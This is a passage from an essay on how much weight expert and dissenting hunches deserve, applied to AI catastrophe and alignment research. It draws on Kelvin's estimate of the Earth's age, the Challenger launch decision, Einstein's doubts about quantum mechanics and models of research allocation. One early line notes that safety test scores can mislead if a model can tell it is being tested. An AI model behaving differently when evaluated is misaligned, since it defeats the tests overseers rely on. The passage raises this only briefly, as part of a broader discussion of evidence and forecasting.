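The behaviour of present models is the most favourable case for learning from feedback. A researcher can change a model's training and see the effect within hours or days, hundreds of times a year. Wen and colleagues' result suggests that there are cues to learn, at least about which methods score well. But the feedback is less useful than it looks, because new models replace old ones every few months and some of what a researcher has learned goes out of date. Safety test scores may also be misleading if the model can tell that it is being tested.

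Few researchers write down their predictions before they see the results, so even in this favourable case most can't know how good their hunches are. The uneasy researcher could start with simple yes-or-no predictions on questions where colleagues are evenly split. Someone who was only guessing would get 26 or more out of 40 right about 4% of the time. A researcher whose real accuracy is 65% would reach 26 only slightly more than half the time, so a test of 40 predictions could easily miss real skill. With 100 predictions, a guesser would get 59 or more right about 4% of the time, and the 65% researcher would do so about nine times in ten. A busy laboratory could collect that many predictions in a few months. A good score would be a reason to take the researcher's next hunch about a present system seriously, even without an explanation.

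Intuition about the pace of AI capabilities has been less reliable. People can draw on useful cues, such as the amount of computing power used in training and the steady rise of many test scores, and they can learn from one-year forecasts because the results arrive soon. The worried forecasters whom Epoch AI scored were mostly right over a year. But the record over several years is poor, and the errors have mostly been in the same direction. Someone who has followed AI for a decade has been able to check only a few separate long-range forecasts, since the improvement in mathematics, programming and general knowledge came largely from the same few causes. A hunch about next year's models deserves some weight if the person has tracked the accuracy of their past forecasts, but little weight should go to hunches about 2040, whether they are of stalled or runaway progress.

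People who can forecast AI capabilities well cannot necessarily forecast how those capabilities would affect the world. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if evaluations found that AI could do certain kinds of AI research. METR ran the study because people disagree so much about how to interpret such results.

AI catastrophe fails both conditions. No one has seen one, so no one can know which signs come before it, and no one would survive human extinction to learn from having predicted it. The absence of catastrophe so far is also very weak evidence. Suppose someone in spring 2023 gave a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and spread the risk evenly over the years. Three and a half uneventful years should lower their estimate only to about 24%. Someone who began at 0.1% would also have expected those years to be uneventful,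 so outcomes have provided almost no evidence about whose feeling was better.

A direct feeling of dread or disbelief about catastrophe therefore shouldn't count as a trained intuition, even when an expert has it. Part of the feeling may still come from something the person has had a chance to learn. An engineer who senses that a certain safeguard is weak can test it, and a historian who has seen many confident predictions of collapse fail can count how often comparable predictions failed. Each would then have evidence about one step in the argument, and could show it to people who don't share the feeling.

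## Historical cases of minority hunches, right and wrong

Nobody can yet check a doubt about AI catastrophe against the outcome, but many older doubts have since proved right or wrong. In each case below, people resisted a conclusion that other experts or managers had accepted, and could only partly explain why. To judge how much weight such a doubt deserved, we have to consider what an onlooker could have known at the time.

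### The geologists and Lord Kelvin

In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Earth was about 100 million years old. England, Molnar and Richter, in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth*, describe geologists' opposition to this estimate as virtually unanimous. Two expert groups therefore disagreed, and who counts as the minority depends on which group one consults.

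Kelvin imagined that the Earth began as a uniformly hot ball of molten rock, then solidified and cooled from the surface inwards. As the cool outer layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth. The steepness of that rise, called the gradient, therefore gives the planet's age:

age = (initial temperature)² ÷ (π × diffusivity × gradient²)

Diffusivity measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, and Kelvin took it to be about 37 square metres a year. With an initial temperature of 3,900°C and a gradient of 36°C per kilometre, the formula gives an age of 100 million years. Kelvin allowed for uncertain measurements by giving a range of 24 million to 400 million years, as the three geophysicists explain in American Scientist (2007). He also calculated that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years. The agreement between the two results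 probably made him more confident in both.

In 1867 Kelvin asked the Scottish geologist Andrew Ramsay how much time the history of Scotland's rocks required. Ramsay could not suggest a limit, and accepted ten billion years when Kelvin proposed it. He said he could no more judge the physicists' reasons than Kelvin could understand the geologists'. Kelvin replied that Ramsay could understand the physicists' reasoning perfectly if he gave his mind to it.

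Ramsay was right that Kelvin's figure was far too low, since the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. But he was wrong to think the Earth's age had no limit, and he did not know where Kelvin's calculation failed. Geologists of the period who did estimate the Earth's age were often less accurate than Kelvin. Arguing with Kelvin also improved geology. By the end of the century, geologists had accepted that the Earth had a finite age and that they should try to measure it.

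John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, found the flaw in 1894. He tried and failed to persuade Kelvin privately, then published his argument in Nature in 1895. Perry thought it hopeless to look for an error in Kelvin's arithmetic, so he examined the premises. Kelvin had assumed that the Earth was rigid and that heat moved through it the same way at every depth. If the interior could flow, hot material would keep rising from below, and the temperature gradient near the surface would stay steep for much longer. Perry calculated that if a solid lid 50 kilometres thick covered a well-mixed fluid, the measured gradients would fit any age up to two or three billion years.

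Kelvin had good evidence for a rigid interior. Studies of tides in the solid Earth showed that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres were as stiff as steel. Perry argued that rock which resists the pull of a tide for hours may still give way to a force that lasts a thousand million years. Kelvin liked to show visitors a material that behaved like this, a layer of shoemaker's wax with bullets on top and corks underneath. After a year the bullets had sunk through the apparently solid wax and the corks had risen to the top. He used this to illustrate the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light, but did not apply it to the Earth.

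Perry had also suggested that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock. Kelvin's published reply, reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, cited new measurements that did not support this assumption. The reply did not rule out a flowing interior. Biologists welcomed Perry's conclusion while admitting that they couldn't follow his reasoning, and geologists took it as proof that their intuition was better than physics.

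Kelvin's ignorance of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, explains very little of his error, though many scientists still believe it was the cause. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface only from about the outer 100 kilometres, so adding radioactive heat to his calculation hardly changes the answer. The geologists who doubted him were right for decades without an explanation. A correct explanation then appeared, but almost nobody understood it, and their doubt later became famous with the wrong one, radioactivity.

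An onlooker in 1867 who respected both groups should have been unsure, because a precise calculation conflicted with a vague but widely shared professional judgment. By 1895 the onlooker could have made a better judgment, because Perry had identified a premise that Kelvin had tested only over short periods.

### The engineers who could not put a number on their worry

Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the Space Shuttle's boosters. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the shuttle Challenger would launch the next morning in freezing weather. They expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C).

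That evening, 34 people at Thiokol and two NASA centres discussed the problem by telephone. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Thiokol at first recommended against launching below 53°F. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold rubber is harder and moves into place more slowly, so sealing a joint with it was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He had inspected the boosters from the 53°F launch and found black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He knew only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data they had.

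NASA's managers had reasonable objections. Gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, shared the engineers' concern but told the Rogers Commission that much of the data was inconclusive. In tests, rings had sealed even with large pieces cut out of them. Four motors test-fired on the ground at 47 to 52°F had not leaked, although Boisjoly points out in *Telecon Meeting* that technicians had repaired the putty in those joints beforehand.

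The engineers worried that a stiff ring might not move quickly enough to seal at all. The objection about cut rings did not address this, because a test of how much damage a ring could survive could not show how quickly a stiff ring would move.

George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice not to launch but would not go against it. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. During the break, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the company recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

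Lund later said that the engineers had found themselves trying to show that the booster would fail: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Normally they had to show that a flight was safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that this was impossible to prove. Even on the fatal flight, five of the six joints of this kind did not fail, so it was not true that cold joints always failed.

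The engineers did have better statistical evidence than they realised. The Rogers Commission plotted the flights with O-ring damage by temperature, then added the flights without damage. The first plot shows no obvious pattern, but the second does. All four flights at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24, the chance that they would include the four coldest is

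(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3%

This slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results. It also can't show how a joint would behave at 29°F. Still, Boisjoly could have used it as a respectable answer to the demand for numbers, and NASA and Thiokol already had the records it required.

Feynman also asked people how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. Working engineers tended to answer about 1 in 100, and managers about 1 in 100,000. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which was close to the engineers' estimate and far higher than the managers'.

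The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the managers made a disastrous mistake, which killed seven people, but were not guilty of misconduct. NASA had seen damaged O-rings since the second shuttle flight. Each time the shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers treated the damage as a little more acceptable, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. In *NASA Cultures* (Vaughan, 2006), she describes the warnings as mixed, weak or routine. For example, a damaged ring might be followed by several flights without damage, and people would conclude that they had fixed the problem.

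NASA made a similar mistake in 2003, after a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for satellite pictures of the damage, and managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) observes that only the pictures could have shown whether the foam was a threat. Vaughan wrote much of the relevant chapter, in which the board concluded that managers should have accepted qualitative and even intuitive evidence when lives were at risk and the situation was so uncertain.

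The Thiokol engineers could describe how the joint might fail and point to physical signs that it had begun to. They lacked only an estimate of how likely the failure was. Their case is therefore good evidence for taking an unquantified worry seriously, but weaker evidence for trusting a worry with no stated mechanism.

### Einstein's inner voice

In December 1926 Albert Einstein wrote to the physicist Max Born that quantum mechanics was impressive, but that an "inner voice" told him it was not yet the real thing. Born had recently proposed that the theory gives only the probabilities of what a particle will do, but Einstein was convinced that nature did not work by chance.

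For several years Einstein tried to find a contradiction in quantum mechanics using thought experiments, and Niels Bohr and others answered them. In 1935, Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published a better argument. Quantum mechanics allows two particles to interact and fly apart so that measuring the position of one tells you the position of the other, and measuring its momentum instead tells you the other's momentum. If nothing you do to the first particle can instantly affect the second, then the second must have had both a definite position and a definite momentum all along. Quantum mechanics can't describe a particle that has both, so they concluded that the theory must leave something out.

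Most physicists were unmoved, because the theory's predictions kept agreeing with experiment and Einstein had not suggested an experiment that would come out differently if he was right. They also had an apparent proof, published by the mathematician John von Neumann in 1932, that no hidden facts about particles could explain the theory's predictions. Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, found a gap in this proof by 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1952 David Bohm produced a working theory of the kind von Neumann was supposed to have ruled out. But in Bohm's theory, what happened to one particle could instantly affect another far away, which Einstein disliked.

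The physicist John Bell, who sympathised with Einstein, asked whether a theory of hidden facts could avoid this feature. In 1964 he proved that no such theory could avoid it and still match all the predictions of quantum mechanics. The physicist David Mermin later devised a simple version of the argument.

Pairs of photons fly apart, and each photon meets a filter set at random to one of three angles, 60 degrees apart. The photon either passes through or stops. Whenever the two filters are at the same angle, both photons do the same thing. The natural explanation, and the one Einstein would have preferred, is that each pair sets out with fixed instructions for all three angles, such as pass, pass, stop.

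There are three angles but only two possible instructions, so at least two angles must share an instruction. The filters can be set to different angles in three combinations, and the photons must match in at least one of them. Over many trials with different angles, they should therefore match at least a third of the time, but quantum mechanics predicts that they will match only a quarter of the time.

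An experiment could now test the doubt. Stuart Freedman and John Clauser carried out the first such test in 1972, using a version of Bell's argument suited to real equipment. Clauser had hoped to prove Einstein right, but the results agreed with quantum mechanics. Later experiments closed the remaining loopholes. In 2015 a team in Delft measured electrons 1.3 kilometres apart and combined the results into a score that could not exceed 2 on Einstein's assumptions. Quantum mechanics allows scores of up to about 2.83, and the team got 2.42.

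These experiments ruled out local hidden variables, meaning fixed properties of particles that do not depend on influences faster than light. The form of Einstein's hunch that he argued for in 1935 was therefore wrong. The vaguest form, that quantum mechanics is not the final theory, may still be true, since the experiments did not rule that out.

Einstein's record would have misled anyone judging his doubt about quantum mechanics. In 1926 nobody alive had a better record of correct hunches about physics, and other physicists had often resisted them. His doubt was still very useful. It led to Bell's theorem, and the strong link between distant particles that troubled him is now used in quantum computing and cryptography. But it took 38 years before John Bell, rather than Einstein himself, turned the doubt into a test.

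### Polanyi's defence of the people who rejected him

Einstein was on the majority's side in another dispute. Around 1914 Michael Polanyi, who later coined the term tacit knowledge, proposed a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas collects on the surface of a solid such as charcoal. Polanyi thought the solid attracted gas molecules over some distance, so they formed a thick layer. He assumed this attraction didn't depend on temperature, so anyone who measured how much gas a solid took up at one temperature could predict how much it would take up at another. The predictions fitted the experiments well.

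Polanyi could not explain where the attraction came from. Physicists had just had great success explaining atoms by electrical forces, and the first layer of gas would have blocked the electrical forces they knew about. The American chemist Irving Langmuir had a rival theory that the gas formed a layer just one molecule thick. When Polanyi presented his theory in Berlin in the early 1920s, Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber told him that he had ignored what scientists knew about the structure of matter.

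In 1930 the physicist Fritz London showed that constantly shifting charges inside molecules produce a weak attraction that a layer of gas does not block. The critics were right that the force was electrical but wrong about how it would behave. London's result removed the main objection to Polanyi's theory, but most chemists kept ignoring the theory for many years. Engineers now use theories derived from it to describe how gases fill the tiny pores of activated carbon, and Langmuir's theory still works well for gases that bond chemically to a surface.

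An onlooker in the 1920s could have seen that the theory made successful predictions, and that the objection to it assumed physicists already knew every important force between molecules. That assumption was plausible, but it rested on a theory of atoms that was less than ten years old.

Despite his own treatment, Polanyi (1963) called the authority of scientific opinion indispensable in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption*, though he thought its dangers were "an unceasing menace to scientific progress". He argued that scientists have to presume that evidence against the accepted view is mistaken, even when they can't say why. Otherwise they would spend all their time on false leads. He also admitted that he would never have thought of his theory if he had known more physics at the time, because the objections would have put him off.

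This defence is stronger coming from Polanyi than from one of the critics, because he had suffered under the policy himself. But his distinguished career in other areas of chemistry made it easier for him to be generous, and we do not hear from scientists who gave up after their only good idea met the same response.

Polanyi's argument is also a better guide to what scientists should believe than to what they should research. If every chemist had presumed the theory wrong and none had worked on it, there would have been little for London's result to support. Scientific authority did less harm in this case because it could keep Polanyi's theory out of the textbooks without stopping him from working on it.

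### Neural networks and OpenCog

An important part of the case against neural networks was a hunch. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest artificial neural networks, those with a single layer of adjustable connections, could not learn certain basic distinctions. Many researchers took this as a reason to give up on neural networks altogether, though a stubborn minority did not. The proof did not cover networks with more layers. For those, Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", which they invited others to confirm or reject.

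Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, when researchers popularised a practical way of training networks with several layers, and faded again in the 1990s. Other methods often did as well on the problems of the day, and mathematicians understood them better. Researchers also feared that a large network would get stuck in a poor solution during training. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others kept working on neural networks. Hinton's main reason was that the brain evidently learns by changing the strength of its connections, so some method of this kind had to work. That was a real reason to believe such a method existed, but not that anyone would find it soon.

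In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a neural network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the correct answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years, and they now underlie all the leading AI systems.

Goertzel was just as sure in 2012, in the exchange with Muehlhauser, that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence. OpenCog combined several kinds of program, including logical reasoning and a simulated form of evolution, around a shared store of knowledge. Goertzel expected the programs to make up for each other's weaknesses. OpenCog has not reached human-level intelligence, and his group later began to rebuild it under the name Hyperon. His hunch that such a system would be benevolent remains untested because nobody has built one.

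Both groups held an unpopular view for years, with more conviction than their evidence supported. Both could also blame failure on a lack of resources. Supporters of neural networks said they needed faster computers and more data, and they were right, but supporters of any research programme that isn't working can make the same claim.

A careful onlooker could have noticed that neural networks, unlike systems such as OpenCog, kept producing small results that outsiders could measure. By the late 1990s, for example, banks were using LeCun's networks to read handwritten numbers on cheques. Goertzel argued that the parts of a system like OpenCog would show little intelligence until they all worked together, so partial progress would be hard to measure. That may be true, but it meant that an onlooker could not tell slow progress from none. This difference would have justified only a moderate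 preference for neural networks in 2000, when plenty of well-informed people thought the networks had reached their limits.

### Why remembered hunches cannot give a success rate

Among these cases, the geologists, the Thiokol engineers, Polanyi and the neural network researchers were largely right, while Einstein and Goertzel were wrong or have little to show so far. This two-thirds success rate can't be generalized to all minority hunches, because people mainly remember a hunch when something important came of it. Einstein's failed hunch is famous because it was Einstein's and because it led to Bell's theorem.

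An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose experts have 1,000 strong hunches against the prevailing view, and 50 of them are right. People remember half of the right hunches and 1% of the wrong ones, which is 25 right and about 10 wrong. A historian who relied on what people remember would think about 70% of such hunches were right, when the true figure is 5%.

The Challenger case has the same gap. To know how often engineers' worries were justified, we would also need to count the worries raised before flights that went well, and there were probably a great many. According to Vaughan, the shuttle had technical problems on every mission, and NASA's list of critical parts was so long that each entry seemed less serious. An onlooker who knew only that some engineers were worried would have known very little about whether a particular flight was unsafe.

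Selected examples can mislead people even when they know about the selection. In an experiment reported in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, people saw successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of university or all graduated, and then bet on a new company. Those shown dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout's company than those shown graduates, although participants acknowledged that the examples were biased. A reader who has just learned about Perry and Boisjoly will probably trust the next lone doubter more than they should.

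A correct dissent can even be a sign of poor judgment. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) found that forecasters who correctly predict an extreme event may have poorer judgment than those who don't. The result came from a mathematical model and also held in two laboratory experiments and in the economic forecasts that The Wall Street Journal collects from professionals. Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited his forecast to a visit to a jeans manufacturer who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

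Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information seldom predicts one. Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to a single sign predict extreme events much more often, so they are more likely to be among those who happen to be right.

Suppose there are 80 careful forecasters and 20 excitable ones, and a crash happens in 5% of years. Careful forecasters predict a crash in 10% of the years that have one and 1% of the years that don't, while excitable forecasters do so in 40% and 30%. When a crash comes, eight careful forecasters and eight excitable ones will have predicted it, so the excitable ones make up a fifth of all forecasters but half of those who were right. If one of those who were right predicts another crash, the chance that it will happen is about 34% if the forecaster is careful and about 7%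 if the forecaster is excitable.

The evidence from real forecasts is fairly thin. A critic on the finance site Daily Speculations objected that it covers only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and relies on an unfamiliar measure of extreme predictions. The forecasts are also of inflation and interest rates, which forecasters predict every few months, so the findings may not apply to a doubt about a research programme. Denrell advises people to listen to forecasters with decent, unexceptional records. This is sensible for someone who wants a single forecast, but a decent record can also come from repeating the consensus without adding any information to it.

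The result is still a reason to ask how often a dissenter dissents. A researcher who trusts most alignment methods but has a bad feeling about one deserves more attention than a colleague who has a bad feeling about all of them. Likewise, a reader who usually accepts expert warnings but can't accept the one about AI deserves more attention than a reader who also dismisses warnings about pandemics and climate change. One spectacular past success should count for little until someone has also looked at the dissenter's mistakes.

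People also come to remember their doubts differently. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission in 1986 that the managers had been under pressure and had made "a very tough decision" that he disagreed with. He later said they had overruled the engineers "without one shred of supporting data". He may have been honest both times, but the later account leaves much less room for reasonable disagreement.

Boisjoly's later account also shows how uncertain the engineers had been. On the morning of the launch, he told two colleagues that he hoped the flight would be safe, but he also hoped the seals would come back burned almost all the way through, so that someone would finally stop the flights. He seems to have thought a near miss was quite possible. Propellant experts had told the engineers that a leaking booster would explode at ignition. When Challenger cleared the tower, his colleague Bob Ebeling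 whispered that they had just dodged a bullet.

The best protection against this kind of hindsight is a record made at the time. On the night of the teleconference, Boisjoly wrote in his notebook that he hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe and that he disagreed with some of the reasons given for launching. The entry shows that he was worried, but not that he knew what would happen. Vaughan warns historians against "the luxuries of retrospection", because once we know which warning mattered, it is hard to see it as one among many.

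### What the useful doubts had in common

The cases are more useful for judging what kind of doubt deserves attention than for estimating how often doubts are right. The doubters' confidence is no guide, since Einstein and Goertzel were at least as sure as Perry. Eminence doesn't help much either. Kelvin was wrong about the Earth's age, and Einstein was wrong both as a lone doubter of quantum mechanics and as a defender of the consensus on adsorption.

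The doubts that proved correct had a more interesting feature in common. In each case, the other side had good evidence, but it came from different conditions:

- Kelvin knew that the Earth was rigid over hours, and assumed that it was rigid over millions of years.
- NASA knew that the joints had held at 53°F and above, and assumed that they would hold at 29°F.
- Polanyi's critics knew which forces held atoms together, and assumed that no others mattered between molecules.
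- Minsky and Papert had a proof about networks with one layer, and others gave up on networks with several.

By contrast, physicists had tested quantum mechanics extensively on the particles Einstein was arguing about, and Einstein was the one extrapolating from experience with ordinary objects. Goertzel was also extrapolating, from separate programs that each did a little to a combined system that would do everything.

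Six cases can't establish a rule, and a shaky extrapolation is easier to spot after it has failed. Every prediction also extrapolates from past evidence in some way, so a determined doubter can always find something to object to. The objection deserves the most weight when the doubter can name a condition that has changed and explain why it might matter. Perry could do this with time and Boisjoly with temperature, but Ramsay could not, so Kelvin had no specific argument to answer.

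Both people who doubt the experts on AI can look for such a condition. The uneasy researcher's colleagues have tested their methods on systems that people can still check. If a method depends on a person recognising a bad answer, it may stop working once the answers become too difficult to judge, which is a possible reason for the unease. The unmoved reader can point, as Sempere did, to the gap between theories about ideal agents and the machines people actually build. But the reader's calm is probably an extrapolation from experience with weaker machines, so it needs the same scrutiny. The geologists were right to distrust Kelvin's extrapolation, but some of them wrongly extrapolated from their own evidence to an Earth with no beginning.

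A doubt is also more useful when testing it takes little time and effort compared with what is at stake. Perry needed a short calculation, and the engineers who worried about Columbia needed photographs. In both cases, the people in charge could have checked the doubt before deciding whether they believed it. Experimenters could do little with Einstein's doubt until Bell worked out what they should measure. A laboratory that refuses the uneasy researcher a week of tests because she has no data repeats the mistake NASA made when it turned down the engineers' request for photographs.

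## Models of how a field should divide its effort

A laboratory can spare a week to test a doubt that is probably mistaken, but an alignment research programme can take several people many years. Whether a doubter should start one, or a funder should pay for it, depends partly on what others in the field are already doing. Philosophers have built simple models of this choice.

### Accepting an idea and working on it

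In 1977 the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as if it were true, for example when deciding whether a drug is safe to give to volunteers. They pursue a theory when they work on it. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, quotes Laudan's remark that scientists often pursue theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". If they worked only on theories they accepted, a new theory could never catch up with an established one.

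Laudan's own rule was to pursue whichever research tradition is solving problems fastest, even if it has solved fewer in total. Fischer points out that this hardly helps anyone choose between new ideas, which have no record to compare. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, instead asks how much scientists can expect to learn from an idea and whether pursuing it would be a good use of limited resources. The idea's likelihood of being true is only one consideration. Scientists may have good reason to test an unlikely idea if the test needs few resources, or to skip a demanding test of a likely idea if everybody already knows how it will come out.

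Some projects teach people something whatever the result. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) gives the example of the search for the Higgs boson, from which physicists expected to learn a great deal even if it ruled the particle out. The uneasy researcher can look for experiments like this. A serious attempt to break the team's main method exposes a flaw if it succeeds, and gives the team better grounds for trusting the method if it fails.

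Duerr and Fischer add that it is reasonable for scientists to rely on loose analogies and rules of thumb when choosing what to pursue, even though these would be poor grounds for accepting anything. Hunches play a similar part. According to the hunch-following thesis, scientists tend to work on the hypotheses their intuitions favour, often without knowing exactly why. The evidence for this is mostly what scientists say about themselves, and they probably remember the hunches that proved right better than the ones that didn't. But the thesis is plausible, because nobody has time to test every hypothesis and scientists need some way to narrow the choice.

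If the thesis is right, most researchers in a field are following hunches too. People with the same training tend to have similar hunches, so they may crowd into a few approaches and neglect any that seem counterintuitive. A researcher with a different hunch can then help the field even if their judgment is no better than anyone else's.

### Kitcher's case for dividing the work

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a day in 1787 when chemists were choosing between two theories of burning. Until noon, the evidence favours the old theory by 51 to 49. Then Antoine Lavoisier does an experiment, and the evidence favours his new theory by 51 to 49. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch as soon as they hear the result. Anybody in charge of chemistry would have wanted some people working on each theory while the evidence was so close.

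Kitcher thinks Laudan's distinction does not fully solve this problem. A scientist who wants only to acquire true beliefs has a reason to work on the likelier theory as well as believe it, since work on a false theory tends to produce more falsehoods. Working on the less likely theory makes sense if the scientist cares about what the whole community eventually learns. But if scientists can read each other's results, even a scientist who cares only about their own beliefs has some reason to choose a neglected theory, because they will learn what their colleagues discover about the popular one.

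Kitcher's main model concerns methods rather than theories. In his story, chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of sticks and balls. Everyone agrees that X-rays give each chemist a better chance, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't solved the problem.

If *n* people use a method, Kitcher supposes that it succeeds with probability

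*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly it responds to effort. The first few people add a lot to the chance of success, and later ones add less and less. Suppose there are *N* people in all, both methods have the same *k*, and at most one of them can work. The best number to assign to the likelier method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) ÷ 2*k*

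Some people should work on the less likely method whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is smaller than *kN*. A large field should therefore spread out more than a small one, and either should spread out less when one method is much more likely to work than the other.

Kitcher also mentions a real case from the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, whether or not their choice was reasonable for them as individuals.

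The model assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer when somebody finds it. This is doubtful for alignment, since a method could work on current systems and fail on more capable ones. A field might then stop looking too soon, or abandon a good method for a contrarian one that only seemed to work.

### Whether ambition spreads researchers out

A community of selfish scientists might divide the work better than a high-minded one. Kitcher imagines scientists choosing between two methods for finding a molecule's structure. He supposes that whoever finds it wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win. As a method gets more crowded, each user's chance of winning shrinks, until somebody would have a better chance with the other method. Under some conditions, such switching brings the community close to the best division of work between the methods.

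Science has a prize of this kind in its priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it, however close others were. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) explains the rule as a way of allocating effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing and so rewards it little, and ambitious scientists take this into account when they choose what to work on.

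Critics think this account is too favourable. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that it assumes published findings will hold up when others repeat the work, which the priority rule discourages them from doing. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that credit also depends on how news of a discovery spreads, which can put some researchers at a disadvantage. Checking a popular method is therefore often the most useful thing a doubter could do, but it brings little credit, and a doubter whom few people follow may not get credit even for a real discovery.

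### When everyone hears the same results

In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. Doctors had been considering two explanations of stomach ulcers, bacteria and excess acid, and most then dropped the bacterial one. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers.

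The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case to introduce a set of computer simulations in 2010, which extended others from 2007. Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe the earlier version. A group of doctors have an old treatment that works 50% of the time. A new one works 50.1% of the time, but for all they know the figure could be 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random credence that the new treatment is better. In every round, the simulation goes through these steps:

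1. Each doctor uses the treatment they think is better on 1,000 patients.
2. Doctors see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
3. They update their credences by the rules of probability, and some change treatments.

If every doctor gives up the new treatment, nobody collects more data on it, and the group never discovers its mistake. Zollman found that this happened more often when all the doctors saw each other's results than when they sat in a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results. In the fully connected group, one unlucky run of patients could lead everyone to abandon the better treatment at once. In the ring, a few doctors were likely to miss the bad news and keep using the treatment, and their results eventually persuaded the others, though the ring took longer to agree.

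Stubbornness had a similar effect in the 2010 simulations. When doctors began with very firm opinions, the fully connected group did best, because no single result could sway everyone. Groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for the community to test them and then ends.

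Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations under many settings, at least 10,000 times each, and found that restricting communication helped only in a narrow range of conditions. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points once the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also benefited less. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the truth 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. The ring always reached it, but took 1,977 rounds.

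Less sharing therefore helps when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are hard to tell apart. Alignment research may often meet these conditions, but nobody has measured it, and Rosenstock and colleagues think the models are too simple to show which real communities they fit. The ulcer case doesn't fit the models very well either, because the doctors in Zollman's model are misled by bad luck, which more data would correct, while a larger study with Palmer's stain would have been just as misleading.

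The reply does not undermine the case for transient diversity. Rosenstock and colleagues say that it was necessary in all the models they discuss, and *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many factors, from individual inertia to sparse networks, help groups by keeping more solutions in play for a while. But withholding good data is a poor way to maintain that diversity. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have some researchers keep exploring an approach that looks less promising, while everyone reads everyone's results. This is also easier to arrange than keeping results from the field. The uneasy researcher could be one of those who keep exploring.

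### One more researcher on a contrarian agenda

An agenda can be unlikely to succeed and still deserve another researcher. In an invented example, an agenda with *n* researchers succeeds with probability *P*(1 − e^(−0.03*n*)), Kitcher's formula with *k* = 0.03. The popular agenda has *P* = 0.30 and 100 researchers, which gives it about a 28.5% chance of success. A contrarian agenda, one that most of the field thinks unlikely to work, has *P* = 0.03 and two researchers, which gives it about a 0.17% chance.

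One more researcher adds roughly 0.03 × *P* × e^(−0.03*n*) to an agenda's chance:

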